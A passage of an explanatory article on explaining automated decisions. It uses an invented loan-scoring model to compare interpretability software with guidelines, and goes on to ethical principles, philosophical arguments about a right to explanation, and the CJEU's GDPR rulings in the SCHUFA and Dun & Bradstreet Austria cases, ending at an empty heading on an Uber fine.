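# Explaining algorithmic decisions in practice: interpretability software compared with guidelines and design practice

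## Algorithmic decisions, explanations and the two ways of providing them

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of computer programs to decide, or help decide, matters that affect people, such as whether someone gets a loan, a job interview, a welfare payment or an earlier date for surgery. Explainability is the degree to which the people concerned can get an understandable account of such a decision. Legislators, professional bodies and the public now widely expect organisations to provide one, which they can do in two main ways. They can run software that computes, from the model, how each fact about a person affected the result. They can also follow guidelines and do design work to determine who should be told what, when and in which words.

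### From application to notice

A loan applicant fills in a form, and the bank may add facts from elsewhere, such as a credit bureau's record of past debts. These facts are the inputs. A model, meaning a rule that turns inputs into an output, uses them to produce a score, a number that usually estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. The bank compares the score with a threshold it has chosen beforehand. At some banks this comparison decides the outcome, while at others a member of staff, the reviewer, confirms or overturns the proposed result. The applicant then receives a notice of the outcome, with or without reasons.

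The model and the rules, staff and procedures around it make up the decision system. The bank that uses it is the deployer, the applicant is the decision subject, and the company that built the model, often a different firm, is the supplier. Explanations should distinguish the model from the decision, because a bank short of money can raise its approval threshold without changing the model. Applicants who then fall just short are refused more because of the bank's finances than because of the model. In *From What to How*, a review of tools for putting AI ethics into practice, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) complained that people working on machine learning tended to assume "prediction = decision", and that few had studied how staff turn one into the other.

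An invented model, small enough to work out by hand, makes the steps concrete:

score = income in thousands + 5 × years at current address, minus 12 if income is below 35 and years are below 3

The bank grants the loan at a score of 60 or more. An applicant has an income of 30 thousand and has lived at her address for 2 years. Her score is 30 + 10 − 12 = 28, and the bank refuses her the loan.

### Why some models resist reading

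Anyone who can add can check that refusal, because the bank's rule is an interpretable model, one whose own form shows how it reaches its output. Many models in use work very differently. In machine learning, a program adjusts a model's internal numbers until the outputs fit a large collection of past cases, and nobody writes the rule down. One common kind of model adds up the answers of hundreds of decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions. A neural network passes the inputs through successive layers of weighted sums, using from a few thousand to many billions of weights.

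An engineer can print all of those weights and still not know why the model made a decision, because no single weight corresponds to a reason. Inputs also act in combination. The invented bank's deduction of 12 depends on income and years together, so the effect of two years at an address differs between applicants. A large model may contain thousands of such dependencies, and nobody has a list of them. The difficulty is even greater with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, according to the OECD's *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an introduction for policymakers and users.

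Sometimes the supplier keeps the model secret and delivers only scores, so the deployer cannot read the model even if it is just a two-line formula.

All this would matter less if models never made mistakes. Morley and colleagues point out that a credit model that is right 99% of the time would still wrongly deny credit to one applicant in a hundred. The actual figure would be at most one in a hundred, since some of the errors will be loans the bank should not have made. If nobody can see how the model reached its score, the applicant has little chance of spotting the mistake, and the bank's staff don't have a much better one.

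### Explaining a decision and explaining a model

The refused applicant wants to know why the bank refused her. A regulator, or the bank's own risk department, wants to know how the model treats applicants in general. Researchers call an account of a single decision "local" and an account of the whole model "global". The invented bank could provide both by publishing its rule, since the applicant could then apply it to her own figures. With an unreadable model, the two accounts have to be produced separately, and either can be a poor guide to the other.

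The deduction of 12, for example, applies only to applicants who have both a low income and a recent move. If the bank has few such customers, a fair summary of the model might leave the deduction out, and an affected applicant who read it would miss something that counted against her. But a regulator could not tell from an accurate account of her refusal alone whether the rule is harder on people who have to move often, and would need many cases to find out.

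Neither kind of account shows whether the refusal was right. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, defines transparency as being able to know how and why a model performed as it did, and being able to justify the outcome and the way people designed and used the model. Inspecting the formula can show that the deduction for a recent move lowered the applicant's score, but it cannot show whether a bank ought to make that deduction, which is a question of justification.

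### How explainability became an ethical principle

Explanation now appears in lists of ethical principles, but two early lists left it out. *From ethical AI frameworks to tools* (Prem, 2023) traces the practice of listing principles to medicine. The Belmont report of the late 1970s, a response to ethically dubious medical research, named autonomy, beneficence and justice. In 1986 Richard O. Mason proposed four ethical issues for the "information age": privacy, accuracy, property and accessibility.

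By 2019 there were too many lists of AI principles. Morley and colleagues cite a tally of more than 70 documents recommending such principles, published within three years by companies, governments and academic groups. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) had already offered a synthesis in five principles. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) then compared six prominent statements containing 47 principles in total. Four principles from bioethics covered much of their content: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. But all six statements also referred to understanding how AI systems decide and holding someone to account for their decisions, using terms such as "transparency", "intelligibility" and "accountability". Floridi and Cowls grouped these under a fifth principle, explicability.

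They defined the principle as a combination of intelligibility and accountability. Intelligibility means having an answer to "how does it work?", which they wanted for patients and customers as well as engineers. Accountability means having an answer to "who is responsible for the way it works?" They intended the principle to enable the other four.

The idea entered European policy almost at once. On 8 April 2019 a group of experts advising the European Commission presented guidelines that included explicability among their principles and set seven requirements for trustworthy AI. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page, the transparency requirement means that organisations should explain AI systems and their decisions "in a manner adapted to the stakeholder concerned". By that standard, the quality of an explanation depends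 on who receives it, so a readable model is not enough. During 2019 outside organisations helped the group test a checklist for applying the requirements, and the group published the final version in July 2020.

The agreement may be weaker than it appears. Floridi and Cowls concede that their six statements came either from initiatives with global scope or from western liberal democracies. Floridi co-wrote the 2018 synthesis, the 2019 comparison and the review by Morley and colleagues, so the three are hardly independent. Still, Morley and colleagues found explainability in the principles that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released in May 2019. They also report a separate survey of 84 documents, in which transparency appeared in more than half but no principle appeared in all.

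### Software, guidelines and what each has covered

A bank that accepts the principle of explicability still has to write an explanation for the applicant. Interpretability software helps by computing how a model's output depends on its inputs. When the model is not readable, the result is a post-hoc explanation, meaning one computed after the fact. Two well-known programs, LIME and SHAP, assign each input a number showing how it affected the output.

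A guideline is a document on how to provide explanations, and may come from a regulator, a trade association or the organisation itself. It might direct the bank to send reasons with every refusal and name a person the applicant can call. Design practice means working with the intended readers. The bank could show a draft letter to a few past applicants, find out where they get confused, and rewrite it. The OECD's *Tools for trustworthy AI*, a framework for comparing such aids, covers a similar contrast in AI ethics more broadly. Its examples include a technical tool (LinkedIn's open-source toolkit for reducing bias) and a procedural one (a certification programme with codes of conduct from the engineers' association IEEE).

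The two approaches have not received equal effort. Morley and colleagues searched academic databases and the web in the first half of 2019 for anything that might help developers apply ethics. They checked over 1,000 results, reviewed 425 sources, and placed what they found in a grid of the five principles against seven stages of development, from the business case to monitoring after release. The most noticeable concentration was in explicability at the testing stage, and it consisted mainly of statistical methods for post-hoc explanation. The column for deployment, when a system starts to affect people, was very sparse, so a bank facing a refused applicant had little to draw on.

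Morley and colleagues suggest two reasons why so many of the tools address explicability. Interpreting a model's output looks like a problem that mathematics can solve, so it attracts people who solve problems that way. Explicability also seems to serve all the other principles, so work on it seems to advance them too. They called the existence of programs such as LIME and SHAP "at most necessary but not sufficient" because these programs do little to help developers give people meaningful explanations. In the rest of the grid, they found that most of the tools and methods came with little help on how to use them, and even the open-source code was often thinly documented and took a lot of skill to use.

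Prem, writing in the journal *AI and Ethics*, went back to 106 references from that review and sorted them by the kind of help they offered and by the ethical issue they addressed. Some offered several kinds, which gave 137 approaches in all. Algorithms and software made up 39% of them. The split by issue is more telling. Prem's cross-count leaves out any figure below two, shown here as "0 or 1":

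| Issue | Algorithms | Software | Conceptual frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 12 | 8 | 0 or 1 |
| Fairness | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Privacy | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Accountability | 3 | 0 or 1 | 4 |
| Ethics in general | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 14 |

People addressed explainability by writing code, and accountability mostly by writing frameworks and "declarations", Prem's word for statements that describe a system or its data to outsiders. Floridi and Cowls had joined intelligibility and accountability in one principle, but the people who tried to implement it treated the two separately. Only two of the 137 approaches were guidelines or codes of practice, and both concerned privacy. None of the 18 references on explainability offered a guideline or a step-by-step process.

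The two kinds of help also have different weaknesses. According to Prem, algorithms are precise but usually address one narrow issue, may work only with particular types of model, and require considerable knowledge of computing to apply. Frameworks are broad but leave the reader to work out what to build.

These counts are good evidence of where the builders of ethics tools put their effort up to 2019, but weak evidence of how much guidance on explanation existed overall. Prem's article dates from 2023, but its references come from a search that ended in July 2019. The search was for tools developers could use, so it was likely to find more code than guidance for, say, a complaints department. Prem also sorted the references by what their authors said they addressed, without testing whether the tools worked, and admits that some cases were hard to classify.

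Much more has appeared since. *The rise of checkbox AI ethics*, a review of reviews, covers 17 articles from 2020 to 2023, each examining 6 to 121 practical approaches. Trade associations have also addressed explanation. *Trustworthy & Responsible AI* (2026), a guideline from the German digital industry association Bitkom, has a chapter on explainability that divides its recommendations into "Technical" and "Organisational", with about two pages for each.

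## Deciding what an explanation is owed for

Interpretability software can compute dozens of true statements about a refused applicant's score. Which of them belong in the bank's letter to her depends on what the letter is meant to do for her, and researchers have thought less about that than about how to compute the statements. In *Explanation and agency*, Jongepier and Keymolen (2022) observe that much of the research on explainable AI is about what explanations are and how to build them into systems, and that lawyers have mostly argued over whether European data protection law already contains a right to an explanation, while few people ask why anyone should have that right.

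### One refusal, five possible letters

The applicant to the invented bank, who has an income of 30 thousand and has lived at her address for two years, scored 28 and needed 60. The bank could owe her an explanation on at least five grounds, and each calls for a different letter.

Suppose a bank explains a loan refusal out of respect for the applicant as someone who makes her own plans. She then needs reasons she can weigh. The bank could tell her that it lends to people whose income and settled address suggest they will repay, and that she fell well short on both. She can then decide whether to try another lender or put off the purchase, without seeing the arithmetic behind the decision.

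If the aim is to help her get a loan later, the explanation needs to include what would qualify her. On her present income, she would qualify after six years at the address (30 + 30 = 60). If she applied again tomorrow, she would need an income of 50 thousand (50 + 10 = 60). A list of whatever lowered her score could mislead her. It would include the 12-point deduction for a low income and a recent move, and she might conclude that a third year at the address would be enough, when it would only bring her to 45. The deduction never decides an application at this bank, because nobody it applies to could reach 50 even without it.

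To contest an error, the applicant needs to know which facts the bank used and where it got them. If she has lived at her address for six years and the credit bureau's file is out of date, her correct score is 60 and the bank should have lent her the money. She could have found the mistake from a single line listing her time at the address as two years and the bureau as the source, but not from an explanation of the bank's lending policy, however careful.

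To hold the bank to account, people need the reasons for the rule itself. One year at an address counts for as much as 5 thousand of income, so they need to know who decided that, on what evidence, and whether anyone considered tenants whose landlords keep ending their leases. No program can compute these answers from the model, because the model doesn't contain them. They are available only if someone at the bank wrote them down.

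A regulator needs many cases to catch an unsafe or discriminatory model, so the applicant plays little part in it. She would only need to be told that someone outside the lending department checks the model, and where to report a suspicion.

A bank could send any of these letters and truthfully say it had followed the principle. Somebody has to choose between them, and the arguments for a right to explanation are mostly about which letters matter.

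### Two arguments for a right

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To justify a right, she has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest against a real threat, that nothing else protects the interest equally well, and that the right's burdens are tolerable for everyone concerned.

She calls this interest "informed self-advocacy". It covers people's ability to have a say in the rules (representation), plan their conduct to meet them (agency), and get mistakes and unfairness corrected afterwards (accountability). These abilities matter most in institutions that have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them, such as welfare offices, courts and, for most households, lenders. Opacity threatens all three abilities. Her opening example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the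 charge for which the authorities execute him, and she insists that a bureaucracy can be as opaque as any algorithm.

The explanation people need depends on the ability it is meant to support. For representation and accountability, they need what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons for it. For agency, they need a particular kind of causal explanation. She wants the bank to tell applicants the rule and which behaviour tends to lead people to repay loans. She distinguishes this from proposals to report which changed inputs would flip the model's output. At the invented bank, "Stay at your address for six years" is correct advice about the model, but staying may not improve anyone's ability to repay, and an applicant who turns down a better job in another town to keep her score up is worse off for following it.

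Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need the reasons for a decision as well as evidence of unfair treatment, even if providing the evidence alone might be cheaper. In 2012 and 2013, Behm applied for a series of low-skill jobs he was qualified for. Every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people in Behm's position have no lawyer in the family. They could have the same evidence and not recognise it, because they would not know what the test was supposed to measure or why an employer thought it relevant.

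The cost is harder to deal with. A general explanation may be too vague to use, while a personal one for every applicant may cost more than an institution can reasonably bear. Vredenburgh proposes that decision-makers give a high-level description of the rules and that people get free experts to help them apply it. She thinks the general rule is often enough to expose a mistake, and cites an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments that assumed people earned their yearly income in equal fortnightly amounts. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in half the year and nothing in the other half would have been credited with 1,000 dollars even in fortnights when they earned nothing and were entitled to claim. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct their debt notices without an explanation of their own case. To support the need for experts, Vredenburgh cites a pilot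 programme in Indiana that automated decisions on welfare eligibility. Claimants received notices citing a "failure to cooperate" and could no longer ring a caseworker to ask which form was missing.

Vredenburgh's proposal is demanding because it calls for free advisers, who cost money and are not supplied by software. It is lenient in letting an institution keep using a complex model and explain it through a simpler one that roughly matches, though she admits that a misleading simplification can leave people with an illusion of understanding. Where the stakes are high and an institution distributes harms or entitlements, she would forbid opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to meet the rules. She also concedes that a society in which credit matters more for people's lives would owe applicants more personal explanations. An explanation is of little use if people have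 nowhere to appeal.

Jongepier and Keymolen start with the individual's deliberative agency, which they define as the ability to reach judgments for reasons and to make and carry out plans for reasons of one's own. A person who lacks crucial information can't do this, however free she is otherwise. They compare withholding an explanation with lying. In Kant's example, a borrower falsely promises to repay money, so the lender agrees to a loan but ends up making a gift. The borrower has used the lender and taken the choice away from him. An institution can do something similar when it doesn't explain a decision that shapes a person's life, or answers her question with technical detail she can't understand.

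Jongepier and Keymolen hold that a gap in knowledge creates a right to an explanation only if the missing knowledge is substantial for the person's plans and some agent or institution is responsible for providing it. A refused mortgage would easily meet both conditions. The applicant can then ask "why?" in the sense of "what for?", which calls for reasons, so a list of causes, which answers "how come?", is not enough. The bank would have to say why she fits the profile of a bad risk, what reasoning lies behind the profile, and why it relies on a score at all. A published lending policy and a helpful adviser might satisfy Vredenburgh, but they would leave part of this unanswered.

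### Objections to requiring explanations

*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) argues that supporters of the principle of explicability wrongly apply it to AI systems instead of to decisions. Some decisions need an explanation, whoever or whatever makes them, and others do not. Robbins demands a reason when his daughter hits her brother but not when she suddenly starts dancing, and it would be odd to conclude from this that children must be explicable. Requiring all AI to be explicable would rule out useful systems, such as a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Robbins reports that the program detects cardiac arrest with 93% accuracy, against 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds sooner.

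This does not undermine either argument for a right to explanation. Vredenburgh's applies to any powerful institution, whether or not it uses computers. Jongepier and Keymolen explicitly reject the idea that machine decisions are special, and argue that a doctor who curtly announces heart surgery over the phone also owes the patient reasons. Robbins himself lists refusing a loan among the decisions that need explaining.

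The problem Robbins raises is more troubling for the bank. Someone can use an explanation to check a decision only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable. But if the bank knows that, Robbins argues, it can write those considerations into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning. This doesn't follow, because a list of acceptable considerations doesn't specify how much each should count. A bank may be sure that income and years at an address are legitimate considerations without knowing whether a year should count for 5 points or 2. It can learn the weights from past loans and still reject any model that uses something off the list. The problem does apply to models that search through hundreds of facts for whatever predicts repayment, since nobody has decided beforehand which of those facts are acceptable.

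Robbins also directs the explanation at the person using the model rather than the person it is used on. An applicant who learns that her ratio of debt to income counted against her cannot judge whether it was high enough to justify a refusal, but a loan officer can. This is true, and the same observation led Vredenburgh to propose free experts. They draw opposite conclusions from it because Robbins wants a human to keep control of the decision, while Vredenburgh wants the applicant to be able to fight it.

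Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, challenges the widespread agreement that there is a "black box problem". According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary, also titled *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan argues that people who call for interpretability rarely make clear whether they want to understand the output, the model's inner workings, or the reasons that would justify the output. They also value interpretability mostly as a means to something else, such as fairness, and there may be better means. For instance, an auditor can look for discrimination by comparing outcomes between groups. American employment regulators use a rule of thumb that a group's hiring rate should stay above 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If a firm hires 50 of every 100 men who apply and 35 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, so the auditor has grounds to suspect discrimination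 without examining how the model works.

Krishnan seems largely right about discrimination, and a bank that relied on applicants' letters to catch it would be making a mistake. But even in discrimination cases, statistics only start the process, because the employer then has to justify its practice with reasons. Comparing groups also won't reveal that the credit bureau has one woman's address wrong. Krishnan's argument works against interpretability as a general-purpose remedy, but it leaves open what each applicant should get. Pedeferri quotes her as saying that she does not make a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

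A third complaint is that the demand for explanations holds machines to a standard that humans do not meet. John Zerilli and colleagues have raised it against calls for transparent algorithms. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) discusses a medical version from London (2019), who argues that doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work, so it would be wrong to give patients a less accurate diagnosis just so that somebody can explain it.

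One reply is to hold humans to the same standard. Vredenburgh points out that British guidance on workplace discipline already expects employers to have clear rules and to record their reasons. Meeting that standard doesn't require a scan of the manager's brain, so a bank shouldn't have to disclose its model's weights either. Buijsman's own reply is that people can make inaccurate decisions even with an accurate model. In an experiment he cites, participants trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with advice from a model that was 86% accurate. They did no better with the advice because they usually kept their first answer when the model disagreed. Recruiters in another study had the opposite problem, as those who used the more accurate of two models put in less effort and did worse.

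These results refute the claim that only accuracy matters, but they do not show that explanations would have helped. Buijsman accepts that the explanations now available typically fall short of what their supporters want. He would rather change the model's role, so that a person makes the decision with the model's support and can explain that decision without referring to the model. At the bank, a loan officer would then need her own reasons for each decision and would spend much more time on each application.

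Philosophers still disagree about whether there is a general right to an explanation. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the moral grounds for explanations require something "difficult, if not impossible" to extract from automated systems. According to MINT's summary, Karlan and Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, and that we need a more precise idea of when explanations matter and why. An organisation can work that out without waiting for philosophers to agree about rights.

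### What caused the refusal and what justifies it

Krishnan compares an account of how a neural network works to a person who, when asked why she gave an answer, describes her neurons firing. Her description may be accurate and complete, but it gives no reason to accept the answer. Similarly, the bank refused the applicant because her score fell below the threshold. Whether it was right to refuse her depends on other things, such as how often people in her position fail to repay and whether the law allows the bank to consider her address.

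In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) bases a proposal for lenders on this difference. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it). A judge may reach a verdict through intuition, mood or bias, but the parties receive a written argument based on facts and law, and any appeal addresses that argument. Górski argues that a bank should not be able to justify a decision by citing only a credit score, just as a judge who relies on an expert witness cannot simply write that the expert has decided.

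Technical explanations belong to the context of discovery, where developers need them to find faults in a model. Górski accepts that use but objects to giving such explanations to consumers, who get either too little (that an AI system was involved) or too much (formulas and weights with no connection to their situation). He calls the result a "regulatory fiction", formal compliance with transparency rules that has no real effect. He therefore reads the right to explanation in EU consumer credit law broadly enough to include a legal justification.

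The lender's letter would have to set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and join them in an argument that both the applicant and a supervisory authority could follow. Górski also points to European guidelines under which a company should say what categories of data it used, why they are pertinent, how it built the profile, including any statistics, and how it used the profile in the decision. The invented bank would have to produce evidence that customers who moved recently repay less often, and explain why it is proper to count this against an applicant. If the bank had simply accepted the supplier's 5 points a year, it would find that it had no justification to give. Exposing that gap may be the proposal's greatest benefit, since feature attributions, the numbers that programs such as LIME and SHAP produce, would not reveal it.

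The main danger is that a justification can be sound but have nothing to do with how the decision was made. Robbins imagines a chess player who makes the best available move, but makes it because it leaves the board looking balanced. Similarly, a lender's model might mark an applicant down for a trait closely correlated with her ethnicity, while the lender's lawyers write to her, correctly, that her income was low for the sum she wanted. Their letter would be persuasive but would omit the one fact that could have won her a complaint. Judges' reasons carry the same risk, but a losing party's lawyer scrutinizes them for flaws, and few loan refusals get that scrutiny.

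Górski suggests that large language models could write the justifications from the case data and the output of interpretability software. This would increase the danger, because a program that can write a fluent defence of any refusal would make it very easy for a bank to defend the wrong ones. Górski acknowledges that such models produce false statements and that the text might be only "seemingly convincing", and he is working on a layer of logical rules to support the models.

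His evidence also doesn't fully support his conclusion. He cites his own studies of how lawyers and other prospective readers coped with technical explanations, such as passages of text with the influential words marked. The readers were unsure what to make of them. This is a reason to doubt that raw software output helps a loan applicant, but it doesn't show that a legal argument would help her more, and he reports no trial in which anyone received one. A justification also might not give her the "actionable knowledge" he wants her to have. The bank could prove that it was right to refuse her at 28 points without telling her that she would qualify after six years at her address.

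A lender could keep most of the proposal's benefits by requiring that the letter cite only considerations that actually affected the decision. Staff can check this by hand if the model is a two-line formula. If nobody can read the model, they would still need the technical explanation to check what their lawyers wrote.

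## Finding out what the law requires

The law limits which of those letters a bank in the European Union may send. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on how organisations handle information about people, gives a refused applicant rights to information about the decision. Lawyers long disagreed about how much she could demand. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, settled much of the disagreement, but deployers still have to work out what makes a letter adequate.

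### When the bank has to explain

The GDPR puts its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's data. In lending, the controller is normally the deployer, but the supplier of a score can be a controller too.

Article 22 determines whether the bank may leave the decision to a program. People have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must let her give her point of view, contest the decision and have a member of staff intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions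 must contain its own safeguards.

When a program does make the decision, Articles 13 and 14 require the bank to tell the applicant so without being asked, and to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the expected consequences. Article 13 applies when the bank collects data from her, before it has decided anything, so this information can only describe the system in general. Article 15(1)(h) lets her request the same information later, including after a refusal. Because the wording is identical, the bank could argue that it only owes her the same general description again.

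| GDPR provision | What the applicant can expect | When | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | Notice that a program decides, the logic involved, the likely consequences | Without asking | How much detail makes the information "meaningful" |
| Article 15(1) and (3) | A copy of the data about her | On request | Which of the data affected the decision |
| Article 15(1)(h) | The logic involved and the likely consequences | On request, even after a refusal | Whether this means the logic of her own case |
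| Article 22(3) | A member of staff, a hearing, a chance to contest | After the decision | How thoroughly the member of staff must look |

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply if a loan officer makes the decision and treats the score as advice. It is then unclear whether the bank has a duty to explain the logic, because the GDPR requires that information "at least" for fully automated decisions and doesn't specify when else. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has argued that a bank could not escape the duty by having someone click "confirm" on every refusal. According to the trade publication PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the authority published a draft in March 2025 in which it expects reviewers to have real authority to overrule the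 program, and to use it when a case calls for it. That is hard to check from outside, because a reviewer who confirms 99 proposals in 100 may be rubber-stamping them or may be working with a good model.

When a bank buys credit scores from another company, it can also be unclear which of them has made the decision. The CJEU ruled on this on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract with the person. The supplier then has the duties that come with an automated decision. Otherwise, the supplier could argue that it had only calculated the score, and the bank could say it didn't know how the score was calculated.

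The SCHUFA ruling did not settle how heavily a company must rely on a score to count as relying on it "strongly". A bank that refuses everyone below 60 points clearly does. A bank that treats the score as one of a dozen considerations may not, and then neither the bank nor the scoring company might have to explain the score to applicants. The ruling also left open what a company has to disclose once the duty applies. That question reached the court through a customer who wanted a mobile phone contract.

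### A refusal over 10 euros a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused to sign or extend a contract costing 10 euros a month with a woman whom the court papers call CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency had already given her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". It challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. On 23 October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the agency should have enabled her to understand how it arrived at the score, or at least given adequate reasons why it could not.

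Telling people that an algorithm weights its factors equally does not explain their scores. Suppose an agency rates a person's age, address and sex from 0 to 100 and averages the three ratings. Someone with ratings of 90, 80 and 70 scores 80, while someone with 20, 30 and 40 scores 30. The agency would truthfully tell both that the three factors have equal weight, but neither could learn from this what had raised or lowered her score.

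Winning did CK little good. The ruling became final and the agency sent her nothing further, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had complied. She sued again. The Administrative Court in Vienna now had to spell out what the agency must hand over, and it appointed an expert, who drew up a list:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as date of birth, address and sex
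- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had given CK on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value (an agency might, for instance, treat everyone aged 30 to 39 alike)

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest.

The information the agency had given CK showed a customer with very good credit standing, but she had been refused on the basis of a profile that rated her unable to afford 10 euros a month. Either the explanation described a different calculation or something had gone badly wrong, and CK could not tell which. The Vienna court feared that a right to information would be worthless if a company could give a false answer. In February 2022 it asked the CJEU what "meaningful" information has to contain, whether the recipient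 must be able to verify it, and what happens when it includes trade secrets. The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK had first won.

### What is enough and what is not

The CJEU first compared the wording in the official languages. The English text uses "meaningful", the Dutch a word for "useful" and the Romanian a word for "relevant", while the Spanish and Polish terms convey importance. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them. They also treated the different terms for "logic" as complementary, including the Czech word for "procedure" and the Polish word for "principles".

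The judges gave more weight to the purpose of the right. A person has the right to contest an automated decision, and she cannot do this effectively unless she understands the reasons for it. They concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced in her case. This had been open to dispute because Article 22(3), which lists her safeguards, does not mention an explanation. The word appears in the preamble, which guides interpretation but isn't binding. So a bank can no longer answer a refused applicant by resending its general description.

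The judges relied mainly on one of the five grounds on which the hypothetical bank might owe its applicant a letter, which is that the applicant needs to be able to contest the decision. They did not ask the agency to show that its factors were a sound basis for refusing anyone a phone contract. Górski wants EU consumer credit law to fill roughly this gap.

The judges held that a company must explain, in concise and easily accessible form, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data, so that she can understand which of her data it used. Merely sending a complex mathematical formula does not meet this duty, nor does describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the model does not excuse the company from the duty. The judges also cited official guidelines from 2018, under which controllers should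 find simple ways to convey the rationale or the criteria and need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm.

This makes the expert's list look odd. The first item is clearly necessary, but the second, the formula, would not be enough alone, and most readers could not follow a complete table of intervals. The judges neither adopted the list nor went through it item by item, so a national court still has to decide how much of it a customer should get.

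Under the ruling, a deployer's account of what it "actually applied" must be both faithful and intelligible, and the two requirements call for different work. A faithful account accurately describes what the model does, and interpretability software may help with that if the model is unreadable. To find out whether the account is intelligible, the company has to test it on customers. An account can easily meet one requirement and fail the other. "We weighted your data equally" is short and clear, but it was hard to reconcile with the assessment that led to CK losing her contract. The judges held that she was entitled to see the profile the operator had relied on, and that the agency had to explain how that result differed from the one it had told her about.

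The judges were less helpful on verification. Under the opening words of Article 15(1), CK can demand her own data and check that they are correct. But the judges did not say the explanation must contain enough for her to test whether it is true. She is entitled to an honest account, but has to rely on an authority or a court to find out whether she got one.

### Explaining by changing the inputs

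For a credit profile like CK's, the CJEU suggested that the national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Researchers use the term "counterfactual explanation" for a changed set of inputs that would have led the model to a different decision. Software can search for such changes even when nobody can interpret the model, so deployers are likely to find the suggestion attractive. However, the judges wrote only that a court "could" accept such an explanation, and they offered it as one possibility among others.

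The invented bank shows how much the judges left undefined. Its applicant, with an income of 30 thousand and two years at her address, scored 28 (30 + 10, minus the 12-point deduction for a low income and a recent move) and needed 60. The bank could tell her that an income of 40 thousand would have raised her score to 50, because the deduction applies only to incomes below 35 thousand. That is a different result if the "result" is the score, and the judges gave a credit profile as an example of a result. But she would still be refused with 50 points. If the result is the decision, the bank has to name an income of 50 thousand, or six years at the address. A third possibility is an income of 45 thousand and one more year at the address (45 + 15 = 60), which may be the easiest for her to manage, but a bank that varied one input at a time would miss it. The judgment does not settle how many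 changes a company must report or whether they have to be within the person's power.

The expert in CK's case gave date of birth and sex as examples of the data behind a score. Suppose a company told a refused customer that she would have passed had she been a man. She couldn't use this as advice, but it would give her excellent grounds for a complaint. A rule that companies need only report changes a customer can make would help her plan, but it would also let them leave out this kind of fact.

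Counterfactuals also leave out inputs that the company did not vary. A letter that mentions only that a higher income would have changed the decision would not help an applicant whose address record is out of date. The CJEU requires that she can understand which of her data the company used. A cautious bank would therefore list those data, with their values and sources, and put the counterfactual below the list.

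### Trade secrets

The agency's main defence had been secrecy. Austria's data protection act supported it by excluding access, as a rule, wherever access would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the competing interests must be balanced case by case and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance.

A company that thinks the required information contains trade secrets, or personal data about other people, must instead give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. Secrets can justify withholding some of the information but, according to the preamble to the GDPR, should not result in a refusal to provide any of it. The same procedure could help solve the verification problem. CK could not demand a year of other people's scores, but a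 court could inspect them to check whether they fit the agency's account.

Suppliers may have less to lose than they fear, because the judges don't expect the customer to receive a complex formula. But even a simple letter reveals something about the rule. If the invented bank tells its applicant that either an income of 50 thousand or six years at her address would have been enough, then four more years count as much as 20 thousand more income. Anyone who guesses that the rule adds up its inputs can work out that each year counts as much as 5 thousand of income. A competitor could learn a lot about a simple rule from a few test applications, but far less about a model with hundreds of inputs.

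The judges gave no formula for striking the balance. The procedure also depends on an authority or court that can examine a model, and on a customer persistent enough to get her case there. Few people would go through several courts over a phone contract, as CK did.

### The fine on Uber

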